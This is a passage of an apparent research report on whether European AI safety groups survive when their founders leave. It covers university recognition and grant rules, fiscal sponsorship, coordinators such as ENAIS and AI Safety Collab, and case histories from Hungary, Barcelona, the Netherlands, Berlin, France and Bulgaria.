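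Groningen's list of recognized organizations for 2026–27 includes no AI safety group. The category for "other" organizations covers student interests, students' beliefs and international contacts. AI safety doesn't obviously fit, but the list includes a real estate club, so the university may interpret the category broadly. VU Amsterdam's *Recognised student organisations* for 2025–26 lists 42 organizations, and none is an AI safety group.

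Support may be easier to get at other universities. Leiden University supports boards of non-faculty organizations that run academic or job-market activities, which fits AI safety groups well. At Twente, founders of new associations and committees can apply for grants for work they have already done that year, according to Student Union University of Twente's *StOF Board Grants*. Most grant schemes favor established organizations, so this one could help a group when it depends most on its founder.

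At the University of Amsterdam, board members' grants can depend on their group's registration. According to the university's *Apply for recognition for a new study association* page, applicants must submit notarized statutes, a Chamber of Commerce extract, the latest annual report and an estimate of each board member's weekly hours. The university reviews recognized organizations every three years. Under its *Administrative Body Membership Grant for student organisation board members*, each applicant must also submit a certified register extract showing their own name. If the old board never updated the register, new board members can't prove they are entitled to the grant.

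A student who receives five grant months or fewer also isn't paid until the end of the board year, so the grant can't replace wages from a part-time job during that year.

### Does affiliation count as recognition?

AI Safety Amsterdam describes itself as affiliated with the University of Amsterdam. An AI safety initiative also appears in the university's *Local AI Initiatives*, a directory kept by a research unit that invites local initiatives to contact it for support. These ties could help organizers get speakers, rooms or introductions, but they don't entitle them to board grants, which require formal recognition.

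British groups can often become societies of their student union instead. AI Safety Cardiff University is one, with a committee and free membership. Students have to join before they can apply for its introductory course, so the union should have a record of them. A successor with that record would be better placed than one who inherits only a WhatsApp chat.

A university can recognize a society that isn't a legal entity. Kairos tells applicants for its support grants that being an official university club doesn't count as being a legal entity. But Dutch universities such as Groningen and Amsterdam require a group to become a legal entity before they recognize it.

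### Fiscal sponsorship

Pathfinder's spending-limited cards are a form of fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered nonprofit, here the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), holds and spends money for a group that has no legal entity. Kairos expected the cards to simplify organizers' taxes and make spending easier to track.

Sponsorship should also help with handovers. Unspent money stays with the sponsor when an organizer leaves, so a successor doesn't have to ask a former student to transfer it. But the sponsor doesn't hold the group's mailing list or its right to use a room, and the arrangement is only useful while someone funds the group.

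Some sponsors take on far more responsibility. At Ashgro, a project legally becomes part of the sponsor, which employs the project's leader and charges a percentage of the project's funding, typically at least 5%. Ashgro considers founding a charity too complex and expensive for many small or short projects, though it has a financial interest in that view. Still, a student group that spends most of its money on dinners probably doesn't need its own charity, while a city group with a salary to pay might.

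### Doctoral students and faculty advisers

Doctoral students and staff usually stay at a university longer than master's students. An adviser who remains through several changes of leadership can introduce new organizers to the person who books rooms and explain why an earlier event failed. The Durham AI Safety team includes doctoral researchers in law and interpretability alongside its student organizers.

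Doctoral students founded the Amsterdam group in September 2023. By its first anniversary it had grown from a handful of researchers to about 60 students and doctoral students (Stoop, 2024, *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary*), still fewer than Groningen's 75 members. One of the founders, Leonard Bereska, approached lecturers individually and persuaded some to include AI safety in their courses. Those courses could keep introducing students to the subject in a year when the group recruits badly.

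The group's website now lists three other people as its directors, while Bereska supervises a research team of master's students. This division of labor is useful because a doctoral student can provide continuity without running every event. But doctoral students also finish their degrees, and a group that relies on one adviser for all its rooms and contacts has the same weakness as one that relies on its founder.

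Faculty advisers can be hard to find. In Vancouver, Lucy and Josh looked for one by going to networking events, using personal connections and emailing professors who had worked on AI safety. They had little time for this and found few faculty members who clearly shared their concerns. In a city with no AI safety researchers, a sympathetic lecturer in computer science or law may be a more realistic choice.

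### Is it worth the paperwork?

The Vancouver group avoided the red tape of becoming an official club, but it had constant trouble finding rooms, which an official club could have booked easily. Its first introductory course alone needed 28 bookings, because four discussion groups each met seven times. The later technical course used two rooms for four hours a week over seven weeks. If club status had saved 20 minutes on each of the first 28 bookings, it would have saved more than nine hours in one term, probably enough to justify a lot of paperwork.

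Yet the group found successors without university recognition. The founders couldn't know how many members they would have gained with better rooms, or how much time the university's rules would have taken.

Those rules can require much more than paperwork. *Student association A.S.C./A.V.S.V. to receive board grants again, subject to conditions* (2026) reports that the University of Amsterdam required the association to plan how it would continue changing its internal culture. A small reading group is unlikely to face such demands, but an organization that depends on board grants can lose them because of earlier members' conduct.

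Registration can reduce an organizer's personal risk. If a student signs a €3,000 contract for a retreat on behalf of an unregistered German association, they are personally liable for it. A registered association is liable for its own contracts, and under German law its volunteer board members generally don't have to compensate the association for ordinary mistakes. But the board has to deal with the tax office and file for insolvency if necessary. Someone willing to lead a weekly discussion may not want those duties, so registration could shrink a pool of successors that is already too small.

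A shared password manager and a fiscal sponsor may be enough for a group that meets in cafes and spends a few hundred euros a year. Registration becomes more useful once the group signs contracts, employs someone or holds money for more than a year. If a student union offers recognition with little paperwork, a university group has good reason to accept it before the founder's last year.

Comparing how long recognized and unrecognized groups last would exaggerate the benefit of recognition, because a group must already be somewhat established to qualify. Amsterdam asks for an annual report, and Groningen usually asks for 75 members. A group that closes in its first few months does so before it can apply, so it would always count as an unrecognized group that failed.

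## Can national and European coordinators keep local groups going?

A coordinator is a person or organization that supports several local groups in a country or across Europe. Coordinators have made it easier for small AI safety groups to run courses and share news. None seems to have published a case of finding a new organizer for a European AI safety group or restarting a dormant one.

A coordinator could help in four ways when a group changes organizers:

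| Task | How it would help | What European coordinators have done |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records and contacts | A successor could recover documents and reach former organizers | ENAIS keeps a directory of people, and Dutch members share a chat group |
| Find successors | Someone could search outside the group when no member wants to lead | ENAIS has advertised for founders of new groups, and EA Barcelona helped EA Madrid change leaders |
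| Run shared courses | A new organizer wouldn't have to build a course in their first term | AI Safety Collab does this |
| Restart a dormant group | A newcomer could begin with the old group's accounts and members | No published case |

Keeping records would probably take the least work. Each spring, an organizer could send the coordinator a copy of the handover document and an email address that will still work after graduation. Member lists are harder to share, because European data protection law requires a group to tell its members who will hold their details. When ENAIS launched in April 2023, it invited researchers and organizers to add their location and interests to a database. A newcomer could use it to find people nearby, but not to regain access to an old group's email account.

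### How AI Safety Collab works

AI Safety Collab is an introductory course that ENAIS runs for many local groups at once. Its central team handles applications and scheduling, trains facilitators and provides a Slack workspace. Local organizers advertise the course, look for facilitators and keep in touch with the keenest participants afterwards. Hosting meetups is optional. A group with too few facilitators can borrow some from other groups, according to ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer*.

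The early-2026 round ran from January 26 to March 1, with an orientation week and four weeks of discussion. ENAIS and colleagues expected local organizers to spend 2–10 hours a week on outreach until January 14, and no more than three hours a week once the course began. An organizer who signed up at the deadline, December 28, would have spent about 5–24 hours on outreach and up to 15 hours during the course.

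ENAIS and colleagues announced the round on December 19, just before Christmas, which gave groups nine days to decide before the deadline. That might be too little time for a successor still waiting for access to the mailing list, though an experienced organizer could manage it.

Figures from a similar German program give some idea of how much work a central team can save. AIS Collab Germany put the organizing effort at 9–10 hours for each person who completed its course, and considered this normal for an introductory program. At that rate, a group with five graduates would spend 45–50 hours running its own course, compared with about 5–39 hours through AI Safety Collab. The actual saving may be smaller, because the German figure may include facilitators' time, which is also needed for courses run through AI Safety Collab.

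ENAIS and colleagues reported that 54% of participants in recent cohorts completed the course, but didn't define a participant. A year earlier, *AI Safety Collab 2025* (Evander H., gergo and ENAIS, 2025) gave a rate of 63%. The German program's summer 2024 round had the same rate among people who attended at least one session, 38 of 60 of whom finished. If the published rates use this method, they leave out applicants who never attended. Among all applicants, 46% finished that summer and 25% finished in the winter 2023 round, when 55 of 118 applicants attended no sessions.

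A local group that recruits ten applicants might therefore end up with three to five graduates, few of whom are likely to want to lead. The Vancouver group's first course produced only one person willing to facilitate the next.

A shared course may also do little to bring people together in their own city. In summer 2024, eight of the German program's nine discussion groups met online. The spring 2025 round of AI Safety Collab had 236 active participants, but only five were in Amsterdam, five in Budapest and four in Oslo. People in a city without an organizer can still take the course, which is an advantage over a course that ends when its founder leaves. But they may finish it knowing more people in other cities than in their own. ENAIS and colleagues credited the program with several new local groups, but didn't name or count them.

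AI Safety Collab also depends on unpaid work. When a commenter asked whether facilitators would be paid in early 2026, ENAIS answered that it couldn't afford to. The German program needed 16 facilitators in its first round, and facilitators are often the keen members whom local groups need as organizers. Facilitating can prepare someone to lead a group, but it also takes time they might have given to the group.

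### ENAIS's own change of director

ENAIS's first board consisted of temporary volunteers, so it started with the same weakness as the groups it wanted to help. The board hoped to fund permanent positions but warned applicants not to quit their current jobs yet. By November 2023, ENAIS had money for part-time salaries, according to HenningB and Herbert.

It then built services for organizers across Europe. In *There are now monthly coordination calls*, ENAIS invited them to a 25-minute video call, usually on the last Tuesday of the month. By early 2025 AI Safety Collab was co-hosting the calls, and organizers could suggest newsletter items through Slack, according to ENAIS's *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard* (2025). If ten groups joined a call, each would have two and a half minutes, which is long enough to announce that it needs a new leader but not to work out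 how to find one.

More intensive help went mainly to people who might organize professionally. In ENAIS's *Start an AIS safety field-building organization*, Gergő offered an advice call to any organizer of a city or national group. He offered hands-on support mainly to those who would consider working at least 20 hours a week, although experienced professionals also had a good chance of getting it. He referred university groups to Kairos. A volunteer-run city group therefore has fewer sources of support, because it can't join Kairos's Pathfinder program and isn't ENAIS's first priority.

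In October 2025, ENAIS needed a new executive director to replace Gergő, who was leaving to direct EA UK. *ENAIS is looking for an Executive Director (apply by 20th October)* (gergo and ENAIS, 2025) offered a six-month contract for 20–25 hours a week at €25–40 an hour, or €13,000–26,000 in total. The contract was renewable if the director performed well and ENAIS had the money. The new director would set the strategy, launch programs and raise money for new projects.

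ENAIS hoped that the new director would start between mid-November and early December, at most about two months after it advertised the job. Hiring a professional can take less time than training a student, but a six-month contract leaves little time to secure more funding. Coefficient Giving can take three months to decide on a grant, so a director who needed new funding would have to apply almost as soon as they had met the groups.

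ENAIS was still better prepared than most local groups. Gergő joined its board and agreed to help hire and train his successor. AI Safety Collab already had its own head of operations, Dennis Howell, and an operations officer, Lili Csabai. Its early-2026 round went ahead a few months after the search for a director began.

ENAIS doesn't appear to have announced whether it filled the job, but its existing staff have continued to launch programs. In June 2026, Lili, Kambar and Dennis, all listed as staff in the advertisement, proposed a nine-week fellowship on how to make the long-term future go well if humanity survives advanced AI (*AIS Collab is Piloting an AGI Preparedness Course*, 2026). In July, ENAIS scheduled the fellowship for August 31 to November 1 and gave Dennis's email address for questions (*Applications Open*, 2026).

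The fellowship was ENAIS's second recent course for people who already knew the basics. In 2025, it had introduced Deep Dive, a more advanced course on AI policy. These courses may help a group keep its experienced members, some of whom could become organizers. They don't help a new organizer recruit beginners in October, and the fellowship explicitly excludes beginners.

According to the advertisement, AI Safety Collab had had thousands of participants. The German program's two rounds and the spring 2025 round had 359 active participants in total, so either most of the thousands came from other rounds or ENAIS counted participants more loosely.

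When a coordinator depends on one person, the groups it supports can come to depend on that person too. According to his EA Forum profile, under the username gergo, Gergő co-founded the marketing agency Amplify as well as leading ENAIS. Amplify ran advertisements for local groups in AI Safety Collab, and Gergő was also on the Dublin group's team. His move to EA UK did not necessarily end any of this work, but few departures from a single local group could affect so many others.

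### Dutch attempts at coordination

Organizers in the Netherlands have tried several forms of coordination since 2022. A retreat that year led to a WhatsApp community, which had 115 members by November 2023. A chat group takes little work to run and doesn't close when one student graduates, but contact between the local groups remained sporadic and informal.

In autumn 2023, organizers tried a national forum with regular meetings. HenningB and Herbert describe a two-quarter experiment involving student and researcher groups from five cities, ENAIS and two advocacy organizations, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory. Each sent one or two people. They chose ambitious goals for the first half of 2024:

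- try three activities for people who had finished an introductory course
- develop a strategy for approaching established academics
- hold a national event for at least 200 people

The members planned to form small working groups to achieve these goals. After the second meeting, they realized that none of them had enough time, and they expected to do little more in the forum than share information and discuss problems. They had already listed a lack of organizing capacity as an obstacle, and the working groups would have required more of that capacity.

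The Dutch groups did cooperate on a smaller task, an online talk and discussion with OpenAI researchers that was held at four universities and drew more than 1,500 people. One organizer, Jelle Donders, led it. A single event has an end date and a clear leader, while an open-ended working group can keep taking time from people who have local courses to run.

The next plan was to pay someone to lead a national organization. In the first half of 2025, ENAIS's *AIS Netherlands is looking for a Founding Executive Director (EOI form)* invited expressions of interest in the role. Herbert and Donders were among the co-signers. The director would work 20–40 hours a week and support local groups in at least nine cities. The planned full-time salary was €45,000–78,000, but nobody had yet secured the money.

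The proposed measures of success included how many people entered research fellowships, changed careers or made new connections, but not how many local groups were still running. A director judged on these measures could score well by helping Delft's best organizer into a fellowship, even if the Delft group then closed.

By October 2025, a national organization existed under another name, the Dutch Network for AI Safety (DNAIS). gergo and ENAIS listed it among the groups ENAIS had helped start and named Dennis Howell as a co-founder. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, advertised a launch evening in *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*, and 37 people registered. It is unclear whether DNAIS ever hired a paid director.

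The state of DNAIS in late 2026 is also unclear. Its last known dated activity was a December 2025 conference workshop on building and sustaining AI safety groups. *The Lineup for EAGxAmsterdam 2025 is Here! Apply by December 8th* lists Andres Jimenez Nanhekhan of DNAIS and Alexander Müller of the Groningen group as the workshop's leaders. DNAIS may have continued without publicizing its work, since coordinators can do a lot through private calls and messages.

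The Groningen group grew into a second national organization, Safe AI Netherlands. Müller, its director, lists DNAIS as a collaborator and reports that more than 100 students have taken its course over at least nine rounds. Having two national organizations gives local groups a backup if one stalls, but it could also leave a new organizer in Maastricht unsure which one to ask for help.

### Starting groups in Brussels and Dublin

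ENAIS also tried to start groups where it saw a gap. In Brussels, Gergő worked with members of EA Belgium on a plan for a paid founder who would run courses for professionals, organize events and start groups at the city's universities. The founder would have had local help from one of his partners, who organized EA Brussels and had lived in the city for nine years. Gergő warned that a badly run group could do more damage in Brussels than elsewhere because of the city's importance in AI policy, and he asked critics to test the plan.

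ENAIS's *Executive Director for AIS Brussels* gave a salary range of €80,000–120,000 before tax, or about €42,000–62,000 after tax. As in the Netherlands, the funding had not yet been secured. The first programs were due to begin in early 2025, but the planned organization doesn't appear to have opened.

Meetups in Brussels have continued with outside help. In February 2026, 47 people registered for BlueDot Impact's *Brussels AI Safety Meetup*, an evening on Europe and the geopolitics of advanced AI. An outside organization can keep a city's community in contact when nobody local has time, but the community still needs someone to run courses and advise newcomers between events.

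AI Safety Dublin got further. It held two courses on AI alignment and one on policy in 2024, followed by a meetup in January 2025, and describes itself as a community of more than 200 people. Its local team consists of a consultant, a data scientist and a researcher who recently finished a doctorate, so they will not all graduate and leave at once, although any of them could still move for work.

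The latest dated event on AI Safety Dublin's website is from January 2025. The site also still describes Gergő as a co-director of ENAIS, so it may have gone some time without an update. The group could have gone dormant, or it could have carried on without listing its events there.

Dublin's organizers could begin with volunteers and a course, while the Brussels plan depended on a salary that no funder had agreed to pay. That may explain the different results, although two cities are too few to be sure. New groups also add to a coordinator's future work, because each will have to replace its founder. If ENAIS helps start ten groups but has no time to support their first handovers, it may have to restart some of them a few years later.

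### Should coordination grow from local groups?

The 2025 plan to build a European network from Zurich would begin with local groups as a test, because organizers lose little if nobody comes. A successful group could grow into a national organization, as EA Geneva grew into EA Switzerland. National organizations would then hold monthly calls with their neighbors, gradually invite others, and eventually appoint one person to coordinate the network. A commenter worried that using one country's name for the whole network would mislead people, and the planner agreed that the network could become a separate organization.

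The case for this order is that national organizers know the local language and politics and can attract more money than a student club. The European network would distribute funding and start groups in countries that had no national organization. The planner suspected that ENAIS had stayed small because it lacked money and the national organizations were still too weak to support a larger network. The plan cites as a model an alternative-protein nonprofit that gives each of its local groups $1,000 a year. At that rate, funding Europe's roughly forty AI safety groups would cost about $40,000 a year.

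The Dutch forum suggests the main objection, that volunteers who coordinate other volunteers create more work without adding anyone to do it. If a monthly meeting takes two hours, including preparation, an organizer who gives 10 hours a month, the median for EA organizers, would spend a fifth of that time on coordination. The meeting is worthwhile only if it saves the organizer at least two hours elsewhere, as a shared course might.

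Expanding from local to national work can also take the best organizers away from local groups. Manon Kempermann, for example, founded the group in Saarland and then joined a national organization. Such a move can help many groups, but it weakens the one that loses its founder unless a successor is ready. AI Safety Bulgaria avoided this problem by starting with national online courses and building a local group in Sofia later.

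A volunteer coordinator also has to survive its own changes of leadership. Suppose a group has an 86% chance of surviving a handover, one of the rough estimates for EA groups, and a coordinator can restart half of those that fail. The group's chance of continuing rises to 93% if the coordinator is always active. If the coordinator is active only 70% of the time, the chance is about 91%:

0.86 + (0.14 × 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.91

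A coordinating body can't help a failing local group if the same person runs both and leaves both at once. A national organization that grows out of one local group is especially vulnerable to this at first. Recruiting coordinators from several cities would reduce the risk, but it would also take time from busy local organizers.

A paid coordinator might need only about 150 hours a year to restart the groups that close. If AI safety groups close at the rate estimated for EA groups, 14% in two years, Europe would lose about three of its forty groups each year. Suppose that restarting each one takes 50 hours of finding a new organizer, recovering accounts and planning the first course. At the rates ENAIS offered its new director, those 150 hours would cost €3,750–6,000. A volunteer who gives 10 hours a month has only 120 hours a year, even with no group of their own to run.

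## What happened to European groups after their founders moved on?

Most of the European AI safety groups whose founders have visibly stepped back still seem to be running. The evidence is thin because groups rarely announce a change of leaders and almost never explain one. It comes from event listings, job advertisements and forum posts, many of them undated. For several groups, the only sign of activity in 2026 is a label in AISafety.com's directory.

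### AI Safety Hungary

AI Safety Hungary has published more about itself than most groups. Its founder, Gergő Gáspár, has moved abroad and now works for EA UK. According to EA UK, he began organizing in 2019 with a university EA group in Budapest. The student group grew into a city group and then a national organization, EA Hungary. Gergő went full-time in 2021.

The Budapest AI safety group started inside EA Hungary in autumn 2022, when Gergő led a technical course for about ten people. He was taking the course for the first time himself, as he admits in *The hasty start of Budapest AI Safety*. This worked because he already knew the participants, some of whom knew more about AI safety than he did. The group officially launched in February 2023.

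The first months strained the team. An intensive one-week course attracted 22 applicants, but Gergő postponed its second half because of internal troubles, and most participants never came back for it. A retreat for about 20 people went well for the guests but felt like "a bit of a mess" to the organizers. Gergő concluded that overambitious goals had probably reduced what the group would achieve in the long term.

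He also hired part-time staff to lead the technical and policy courses so that he could focus on operations and strategy. One of them had discovered AI safety at the group's hackathon. The hires also meant that the group could teach without him, which few founders arrange in their first year.

In early 2024 the group began recruiting across the country and changed its name from Budapest AI Safety. EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary's *Growing together* reports that four staff worked a combined 70 hours a week at the start of that year, and that by autumn five staff worked a combined 86 or so, a little over two full-time jobs. Volunteers did most of the facilitating.

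More staff and paid advertising attracted more applicants to the introductory course but did not increase the number who finished it. Applications rose from 38 in autumn 2023 to 136 a year later, while completions fell from 16 to 14. All the courses had moved online by then. The organizers thought online participants probably felt less part of the community, but accepted this because online courses were cheaper and easier to expand. This may make it harder for a group to find local successors.

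Even with five paid people, the group depended on individuals for some tasks. An intern ran its social media well in spring 2024, but the accounts went mostly quiet when the intern left, because nobody had set up a way for others to keep posting.

Gergő left gradually. He had been dividing his time between the group, ENAIS and Amplify. His successor, Milán Alexy, had commented on a draft of Gergő's account of the early months and was managing EA Hungary's volunteers by 2024, so the two worked together for well over a year before Gergő moved to London. By January 2026, when AI Safety Hungary advertised for an operations lead, Alexy was the director and Gergő was an adviser. Gergő's EA Forum profile mentions the job in Britain but still describes him as leading the Hungarian group.

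The paid team may have shrunk. The advertisement named Alexy as the only person running the group, with three advisers, and offered 15–30 hours of work a week. If Alexy works 40 hours, the new hire would bring the total to 55–70 hours a week, compared with 86 in autumn 2024. The contract would last about five months after a two-month trial, and renewal depended partly on funding. The advertisement also said that much of the job's value would come from later founding or joining other organizations, so the group expected the new hire to leave eventually.

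AISafety.com's *In-person AI safety communities* rated the group very active in spring 2026, so the group had survived the change of director, though probably with less paid time than before.

### AI Safety Barcelona

AI Safety Barcelona changed leaders at about the time its main supporter, EA Barcelona, lost its funding, a grant that ended in December 2025. EA Barcelona had helped the group form in 2024. Chengheng Li and Melanie Brennan, one of EA Barcelona's paid organizers, hosted the group's spring 2025 general meeting, which had 22 attendees (*AI Safety Bcn Spring 2025 GM*, 2025). They planned to announce two reading groups and a hackathon there. The group became a registered association in 2025.

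The next leader came from outside the group. Brennan and Lara report that David Bravo first got involved with EA Barcelona in May 2025. He went to an EA conference in London and a national retreat, then joined Darcy Robertson in leading an EA group at Pompeu Fabra University, where they ran an introductory course. By January 2026 he was applying for money to lead AI Safety Barcelona.

Bravo went from newcomer to prospective director in about eight months. In a study for CEA, Antonio recommends starting the search for a successor 12 to 18 months ahead, so on that timetable Bravo would have arrived too late to be considered. But he had unusual help from the student group, which gave him somewhere to practice, and from Brennan and Anthony Lara, who mentored him throughout. He said managing both groups would have been much harder without them.

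Nobody appears to have published why the leadership changed, or whether Li left the group or only stopped hosting its events. In April 2026, IAS, a Spanish-language AI safety community, announced Bravo of AI Safety Barcelona as a speaker at its first gathering in Madrid (IAS, 2026). IAS and BlueDot Impact's *IAS X BlueDot Impact* calls him the group's director. It is unclear whether he got the grant he was seeking.

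His move could leave the student group short of a leader, although Robertson may be able to carry on. Antonio had also seen promising EA organizers elsewhere leave for AI safety groups. Brennan and Lara planned to pass resources and knowledge to AI Safety Barcelona during 2026, but now as volunteers. A group needs the most help during a handover, when its new leader is least experienced, and the Barcelona group will have had less help than in 2025.

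### The Dutch groups since 2023

The Netherlands has the closest thing to a proper follow-up study, because HenningB and Herbert described six local groups in November 2023, before anyone could know which would last. By then, 48 people had completed an introductory course in Delft, 40 in Groningen, 35 in Utrecht, 20 in Amsterdam and 19 in Tilburg. Eindhoven's group had also run courses and hosted hackathons, but the count did not include it.

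All six groups were still in AISafety.com's directory in spring 2026. The directory rated Groningen and Utrecht very active, and Delft, Eindhoven, Amsterdam and Tilburg active. Utrecht was rated above Delft even though Delft had started more strongly. Delft had the most graduates in 2023 and supplied 55 of the 74 people who had attended hackathons, while Utrecht had supplied none.

All six Dutch groups lasted the roughly 28 months between the two lists. At the closure rate estimated earlier for EA groups, 14% in two years, each group would have about an 84% chance of lasting that long, and the chance that all six would last is about 35%. The typical university organizer in the 2019 survey was more pessimistic, and gave a group roughly a 65% chance of surviving one change of organizers. At that rate, the chance of all six surviving would be about 7.5% if each group changed organizers once,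 and about 0.6% (0.65¹²) if each changed twice.

The Dutch result therefore fits the census estimate much better than it fits the organizers' fears. But six groups is a very small sample. Even if the true survival rate over this period were only 55%, all six would survive about one time in 36. The groups also share people, so they aren't six independent tests. For example, Jelle Donders founded two of them, and Patrik Bartak helped coordinate Delft before advising Amsterdam.

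The result also depends on the directory being right, and other evidence is patchy:

- **Amsterdam.** AI Safety Amsterdam now has three directors in place of its founders, and they divide operations, research and communication among themselves. The group held weekly lunches in autumn 2023 and still advertises one, so at least one regular activity outlasted the change of leaders.
- **Eindhoven and Tilburg.** Neither group seems to have announced a successor to Donders. The Eindhoven AI Safety Team's page on the EA Forum gives its aims but no upcoming events. No dated activity is on record for either group since November 2023, apart from the directory's label.
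- **Groningen.** The group, now part of Safe AI Netherlands, has taught more than 100 students, compared with 40 who had completed its course by late 2023. AI Safety Initiative Groningen also runs research groups, including on AI's effects on work and democracy.
- **Utrecht.** The group has no website, so someone who judged groups by their websites would have written off one of the two most active in the country.

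Delft's record is similar to Eindhoven's. Its organizers were hosting sessions on research papers in November 2023, and the directory lists it as active, but there is little dated evidence from the time in between.

### Berlin and Saarland

AI Safety Berlin, a young group, has added organizers before losing its most visible one. When it launched in February 2025, it said in ENAIS's newsletter that it had no funding, that its organizers worked on it in a personal capacity, and that it was looking for co-organizers. Guy and Manuel hosted its *AI Safety Meetup*, which 43 people attended. The invitation's suggested reading covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the $500 billion Stargate project, so the meetup probably took place in early 2025.

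Guy told a local audience in July that he was also working for a task force on protecting advanced AI models from the most capable attackers. AI Safety Berlin's undated invitation, *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ CIC*, names four organizers (Manuel, Alex, Trevor and Julian), so the group no longer relies on two people. Guy is not one of the four. He may have left, or he may belong to "the rest of the AI Safety Berlin Team", which the invitation also mentions.

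It also rents desks in a shared office and lets people working on AI safety use them for free. The group doesn't disclose who pays, so it may have found a funder since its launch, or the organizers may be covering the cost themselves.

AI Safety Berlin's largest listed event, *Getting European AI Right*, drew 206 people to the Hertie School, a public policy university, where a student-led AI policy group co-hosted it. City and student groups can help each other because students can usually get a lecture hall more easily, and a city organizer like Manuel may still be there after the students graduate.

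The directory rated AI Safety Saarland active in spring 2026, after its founder, Manon Kempermann, had started working for Safe AI Germany. No account of the handover seems to exist. Kempermann may still help the group, since Safe AI Germany supports work across the country.

### France and Bulgaria

In France, some organizers stayed in the field by building an organization that could employ them. Students from the country's four *écoles normales supérieures*, all selective universities, founded EffiSciences and ran it as a national group from the start. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a professional AI safety center, later grew out of EffiSciences.

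Charbel-Raphaël Segerie followed the same path. He was head of AI at EffiSciences and is now executive director of CeSIA. He also organized ML4Good, a series of AI safety bootcamps, and taught an AI safety seminar in a French master's program.

CeSIA's growth removed one common reason for organizers to leave, the lack of AI safety jobs nearby. By early 2025, CeSIA was working with Markov, a Berlin-based researcher who spoke at the meetup Guy and Manuel hosted. It is less clear what happened to EffiSciences' student activities after CeSIA split off. A new professional center can thrive while the group that produced it declines, so a count that includes only the center would miss the decline.

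AI Safety Bulgaria also began at the national level. A few volunteers started it in 2024 with online courses, and by mid-2025 they were building a local group in Sofia. Starting online let them look for members nationwide, since any one city might have had too few. The directory rated the organization active in spring 2026. None of its founders appears to have announced a departure, so there is no public record yet of how it fares without them.

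### Groups that stopped or started again

Uppsala's is the only inactive European AI safety group in the directory with a published reason for its inactivity, which is that the original organizer no longer had time. The groups in Munich and Würzburg may also have lost their founders, or they may have failed while their founders were still in charge.

A better-documented failure comes from an EA group. In autumn 2023, EA Hungary found two promising students at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics and helped them start a group there. The students ran an introductory course for eight people and joined an outside support program for organizers. Then the group went dormant. EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary gave no reason, but it can't have been a complete lack of help, because the students had the outside program and paid, experienced organizers in the same city.

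No European AI safety group appears to have published an account of closing and later restarting. The closest European example is EA Barcelona, which Brennan revived with a part-time grant in 2023. She had helped lead the original meetups with Sam Baskeyfield and Pablo Rosado, but she had to rebuild the group's basic communications, including a WhatsApp community and a Facebook page.

Brennan had mostly her own experience to build on. She knew the city and the people previously involved, and Rosado, who is also her partner, later became one of the group's strategic advisers. A newcomer with the same grant would have started with almost nothing. EA Madrid also relaunched in 2024, with advice from EA Barcelona, and changed leaders successfully the following year. Its organizers do not seem to have described what survived from the earlier group.

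By contrast, the American students restarting the AI safety group at the University of Pennsylvania had not run the old group but could try to recover its accounts and data, which, according to Hazem and galchen2, included an official club page. Newcomers can use old accounts to find former members, who may remember why earlier activities failed. The students also had two mentors and funding through Kairos's Pathfinder program.

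### Comparing the groups

The last column gives the directory's rating in spring 2026. CeSIA is a professional center rather than a local group, so it has no rating here.

| Group | Started | What changed | Known support | Latest dated activity found | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Hungary | Autumn 2022 | Founder moved to London; a colleague became director | EA Hungary, grants, paid staff | Job advertisement, January 2026 | Very active |
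| AI Safety Barcelona | 2024 | New director by April 2026; reason not published | EA Barcelona | Madrid talk announced, April 2026 | Active |
| Amsterdam | September 2023 | Three new directors; a founder supervises research | University ties | No activity found since September 2024 | Active |
| Delft | By November 2023 | A former coordinator now advises Amsterdam | Dutch forum | No activity found since November 2023 | Active |
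| Eindhoven and Tilburg | By November 2023 | Founder moved into AI governance | Dutch forum | No activity found since November 2023 | Active |
| Groningen | By November 2023 | Grew into a national organization | Safe AI Netherlands | Director's conference workshop, planned for December 2025 | Very active |
| AI Safety Berlin | Launched February 2025 | Team grew from two named organizers to at least four | None at launch | Talk, July 2025 | Very active |
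| AI Safety Saarland | Not published | Founder joined a national organization | Not published | None found | Active |
| AI Safety Bulgaria | 2024 | No departure published | Volunteers | Building a Sofia group, mid-2025 | Active |
| CeSIA | Not published | Grew out of EffiSciences; a student organizer became director | Not published | Staff talk in Berlin, early 2025 | None |

The better-documented surviving groups each had someone who knew the old organizers and worked with the new ones. In Hungary this was Gergő, and in Amsterdam it was probably Leonard Bereska, a founder who still supervises research there. Barcelona's group had Brennan, who co-hosted its 2025 general meeting and then mentored Bravo. Berlin has Manuel, who has been there since the early meetups. Handover guides recommend this kind of overlap, although none of these groups has said that it followed one.

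The other likely explanations are weaker, because groups that stopped had some of the same advantages. The Budapest students had a neighboring EA group to help them, as AI Safety Barcelona did, and they had already run a course. Munich's group described itself as a hub for research and coworking, both of which AI Safety Berlin now offers. The directory describes the Würzburg and Aachen groups almost identically, as student-led initiatives to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but Aachen's is very active and Würzburg's is inactive.

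Location also doesn't distinguish the groups that stopped from those that continued. The group in Munich, a large city with major universities, stopped. Tilburg is much smaller, and its group had the fewest graduates of the five Dutch groups counted in 2023, but it is still listed as active.

Funding alone doesn't explain survival either. AI Safety Hungary had the equivalent of more than two full-time paid staff, while AI Safety Berlin launched with no funding. Pay may still have made the Hungarian handover easier, since Alexy had time to learn the work before taking over, and a volunteer with a degree to finish might not have stayed that long.

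### How far can these histories be trusted?

Founders or original organizers appear to have stepped back from running six European AI safety groups, in Hungary, Amsterdam, Eindhoven, Tilburg, Saarland and Uppsala. The directory rated five of the six (83%) active or very active in spring 2026. But this share may overstate survival, because groups that survive are easier to find. Suppose founders leave 20 groups and ten survive. If all ten survivors leave a public record of the change but only two of the closed groups do, an outsider will find 12 cases and count ten survivors, also 83%, even though half of the 20 groups closed.

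The Dutch comparison mostly avoids this problem, because its list of groups dates from before the outcome. Its weakness is that "active" could mean a weekly course for 30 people or an occasional meetup for four, so a group could have lost most of its activity and still count as active.

Most of the leadership changes are also recent. Alexy and Bravo had been in charge for a few months at most when the latest evidence about their groups appeared, and neither had needed to find a successor yet. Some community organizers suspect that second handovers are harder than first ones, in which case these groups have not yet faced their hardest handover.

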